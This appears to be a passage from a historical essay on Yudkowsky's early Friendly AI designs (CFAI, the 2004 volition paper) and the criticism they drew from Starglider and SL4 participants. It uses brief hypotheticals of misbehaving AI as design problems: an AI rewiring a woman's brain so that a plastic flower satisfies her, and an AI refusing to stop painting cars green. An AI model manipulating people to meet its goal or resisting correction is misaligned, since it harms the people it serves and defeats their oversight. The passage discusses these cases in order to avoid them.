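He begins with a simplified picture in which people and AIs both maximise a utility function. The designer shouldn't give the AI a separate goal of satisfying people's utility functions. Suppose a woman wants a garden, and the best one the AI can make would satisfy her 7 out of 10. The AI could also alter her brain so that a plastic flower satisfied her completely. An AI with the goal of satisfying her scores the alteration at 10 and carries it out. If the designer instead gives the AI the woman's utility function, the AI scores the altered future by her present wish for a garden, and the plastic flower gets almost nothing.

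The second step is to admit that people don't have utility functions. They face choices that a utility function can't easily describe, such as whether to look for the best option or accept one that is good enough. A utility function also doesn't determine whether to use a version of the theory that allows infinite values. Mitchell Porter, another participant, had worried about how an AI should choose between such systems.

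In the third step, Yudkowsky treats a person as a process that produces decisions. He points out that expected utility theory originally started from decisions and derived wants from them. Its founders proved that if decisions obeyed certain rules of consistency, a utility function could summarise them. The AI should therefore work out what extrapolated humanity would decide, which covers more than what humanity would want. Extrapolated humanity could, for example, decide how to represent people's wants, or decide to replace the AI with something else.

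This also removes a weakness in the first step. A utility function copied from the woman would be fixed, like the goals of the AI that refuses to stop painting cars green, so it would preserve any mistakes she had made. An AI that copied her way of deciding would also be able to change its mind, as she can.

Yudkowsky kept half of CFAI's external reference semantics, although he seems to reject it when he writes that humanity's volition "is not an external thing that an independent FAI tries to satisfy". What humanity would decide is still a fact outside the machine, and the AI can still be wrong about it. In the 2004 paper he wanted to define the question so that ordinary reasoning from evidence could answer it. He dropped the AI's separate desire to satisfy whatever it finds. If the extrapolation starts from people as they are today, the AI gains nothing by altering them.

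Yudkowsky couldn't yet define this formally. The prediction also raised another problem, because an AI that modelled people in enough detail might create conscious beings inside its simulations. Forbidding this might bias its predictions, and he asked readers to ask him about it again in a year.

### The declaration of 2009

Yudkowsky called CFAI obsolete in a comment on one of his own essays. He had published the essay on 7 February 2009, according to MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Thing That I Protect*. Readers were arguing about whether his 2004 proposal would erase the values people get from their culture. One quoted CFAI's rule that the AI should base its principles on the panhuman and gaussian layers, and asked whether that wouldn't erase those values.

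"CFAI is obsolete," Yudkowsky replied, and he told readers not to treat anything in it as his current view unless he said so. He thought each remaining part had been made obsolete by the 2004 paper, by some post on Overcoming Bias, the blog where he had been writing since 2006, or by a good AI textbook such as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. On his homepage, he warned readers more broadly to assume that a different person with the same name had written anything from 2001 or earlier, and he described 2002 to 2003 as "an iffy call".

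He also partly answered the question. He said that, other things being equal, the more an extrapolation depends on people's present beliefs and values, the less likely different people's results are to overlap. This was a reason for CFAI's rule, and he still thought it was sound.

The claim about the three replacements is easy to test roughly.

| Part of CFAI | What could replace it in 2009 |
|---|---|
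| Supergoals, subgoals and desirability | The textbook, under standard names such as expected utility and planning |
| Why an AI wouldn't resent its makers | His essays on the mistake of imagining AIs as people |
| Shapers, anchors and the three layers | The 2004 paper |
| Injunctions | *Ethical Injunctions*, an essay from October 2008 |
| Programmer affirmations | The textbook for the arithmetic, but not for an AI that comes to distrust its programmers |
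| Repairing the design as a fallible attempt | The 2004 paper, but only for the definition of Friendliness |
| Wisdom tournaments and the flight recorder | Neither the 2004 paper nor the textbook |

The claim holds up well for the first three rows. CFAI's formula for desirability is ordinary expected utility, and the textbook explains it better. A reader immediately questioned the fourth row because injunctions weren't in the 2004 paper and were unlikely to be in a textbook. He asked whether people should quote such passages, paraphrase them or avoid reading them. The 2008 essay covers the basic idea, though it is mainly about rules that people should keep even when their own reasoning seems to justify an exception.

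The last three rows fit badly. They concern how to raise and inspect a young AI, which the 2004 paper leaves out and a general textbook had no reason to cover, since few researchers at the time were trying to raise an AI that could rewrite itself. Yudkowsky may have meant that he no longer believed in these methods, rather than that somebody had explained them better elsewhere. His comment doesn't make clear which parts of CFAI he thought were wrong and which were just badly expressed.

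Yudkowsky's main replacement for the design was a 2004 paper, which he also marked as slightly obsolete when he released it. A commenter on *What I Think, If Not Why* pointed this out and added that he had said nothing about progress since.

### Starglider's criticism and Anissimov's defence

The institute still linked to CFAI from its FAQ when the document was about ten years old. In the LessWrong thread *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, somebody who had followed the link asked whether CFAI was worth reading. One person answered that Yudkowsky said no, that Michael Anissimov, who worked for the institute, disagreed, and that Starglider had written a detailed criticism. Starglider was the online name of an AI developer who had been active on SL4. The thread doesn't repeat either man's arguments.

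Starglider says in *Mini-FAQ on Artificial Intelligence* that he was a research associate at the Singularity Institute from about late 2004 to late 2005. He calls CFAI "horribly wrong" about how to solve the problem of Friendliness, but still a fairly good technical description of the problem. He adds that Yudkowsky shares the first opinion, so his criticism isn't independent evidence against the design.

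He doesn't list CFAI's errors there, but his advice on AI design shows which of its ideas he had kept. He thought adversarial methods were doomed, that an AI would have no resentment unless somebody put it there, and that designers must never confuse probability with desirability. He also liked the term "causally clean", which is close to CFAI's "cleanly causal", for the kind of goal system he wanted.

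Starglider differed from CFAI on two points. He didn't want specific prohibitions in the goal system, because he thought they usually showed that the designer lacked confidence in the general goals. CFAI used injunctions for almost the opposite reason, since Yudkowsky expected a young AI to reason badly even from good goals. Starglider also required proof that the goals would stay the same. If an AI could change its mind about being Friendly without outside interference, he said, its designers hadn't solved the problem. He expected the people on a real project to launch their AI after perhaps six months of checking proofs without finding another error, and to hope they hadn't missed anything.

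The second requirement is less opposed to CFAI than it looks, because CFAI's AI was supposed to revise its description of Friendliness while continuing to aim at the same thing. But Starglider wanted a proof that the AI would keep the same aim, and CFAI didn't contain one.

Anissimov's disagreement appears in the LessWrong thread, but his reasons don't. Other people there defended CFAI, mostly as an introduction. One thought it lacked mathematical rigour but was still good at answering questions such as why anyone should build AI at all. Another argued that readers couldn't understand the motives for the 2004 proposal without it. A third reported that a few people at the institute thought it made important points that appeared nowhere else. One admirer accused Yudkowsky of "brand control", saying he had disowned, deleted or held back a lot of excellent early work.

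These defenders and Starglider could nearly all be right. None of the defenders claimed that somebody could build a safe AI by following CFAI, and Starglider didn't deny that CFAI explained the danger well.

### Whether the critics changed his mind

Yudkowsky does not credit the critics in his own account. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he says that unspoken doubts had been accumulating before the realisation of late 2002, but he does not say where they came from. He wrote this almost six years later to explain a lesson about caution rather than the history of a theory.

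Hibbard's formal critique and Yudkowsky's reply of 10 May 2003 came too late to cause the realisation of "late 2002". Goertzel's main objections and the questions from Anand and Smigrodzki came earlier in 2002. Hibbard and Yudkowsky also argued about reinforcement learning that December, but "late 2002" is too imprecise to show whether the argument came before or after the realisation. In a message of 9 December 2002, Yudkowsky said he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, if somebody would provide at least $100 million a year. One of the essay's readers couldn't tell whether he had already changed his mind about AI when he wrote it.

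Goertzel is the most likely influence on Yudkowsky's realisation that he didn't know whether CFAI's structure would hold, because Goertzel had been arguing that nobody could yet tell. If Goertzel did persuade him, it was only of the problem and not of the remedy. Goertzel wanted to build simpler AIs and experiment on them, while Yudkowsky decided to stop and work on the theory.

The critics may have had more effect on the 2004 proposal. Smigrodzki's example of hot and iced tea had exposed a weakness in CFAI's search for a common centre. Under the new proposal, wishes for hot and iced tea would interfere with each other, so the AI would leave people's tea alone. The new definition also avoided the undefined words Hibbard had complained about. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* repeatedly warns of a solar system covered with tiny smiley faces, which resembles Yudkowsky's argument against Hibbard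 the year before. But it doesn't name Goertzel, Smigrodzki or Hibbard, and Yudkowsky could have found the same problems himself.

Yudkowsky says he began thinking about models of Friendliness based on volition when he read Greg Egan's 1997 novel *Diaspora*. The paper's questions and answers also credit several people, including Rovner and Samantha Atkins, but they were responding to a proposal he had already made.

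The surviving statements therefore don't show whether SL4's critics caused the change or Yudkowsky made it independently. He didn't want the list to decide what a Friendly AI should do. The 2004 paper set a fee for arguing on SL4 about what humanity's volition would be, from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for arguing until the Singularity. Anyone could still point out a problem in the theory for free. Starglider recalled many arguments at the institute about the value of practical experience, in which Yudkowsky held that a higher IQ always mattered more. If that is accurate, Goertzel's years of building AI systems would have mattered little to him.
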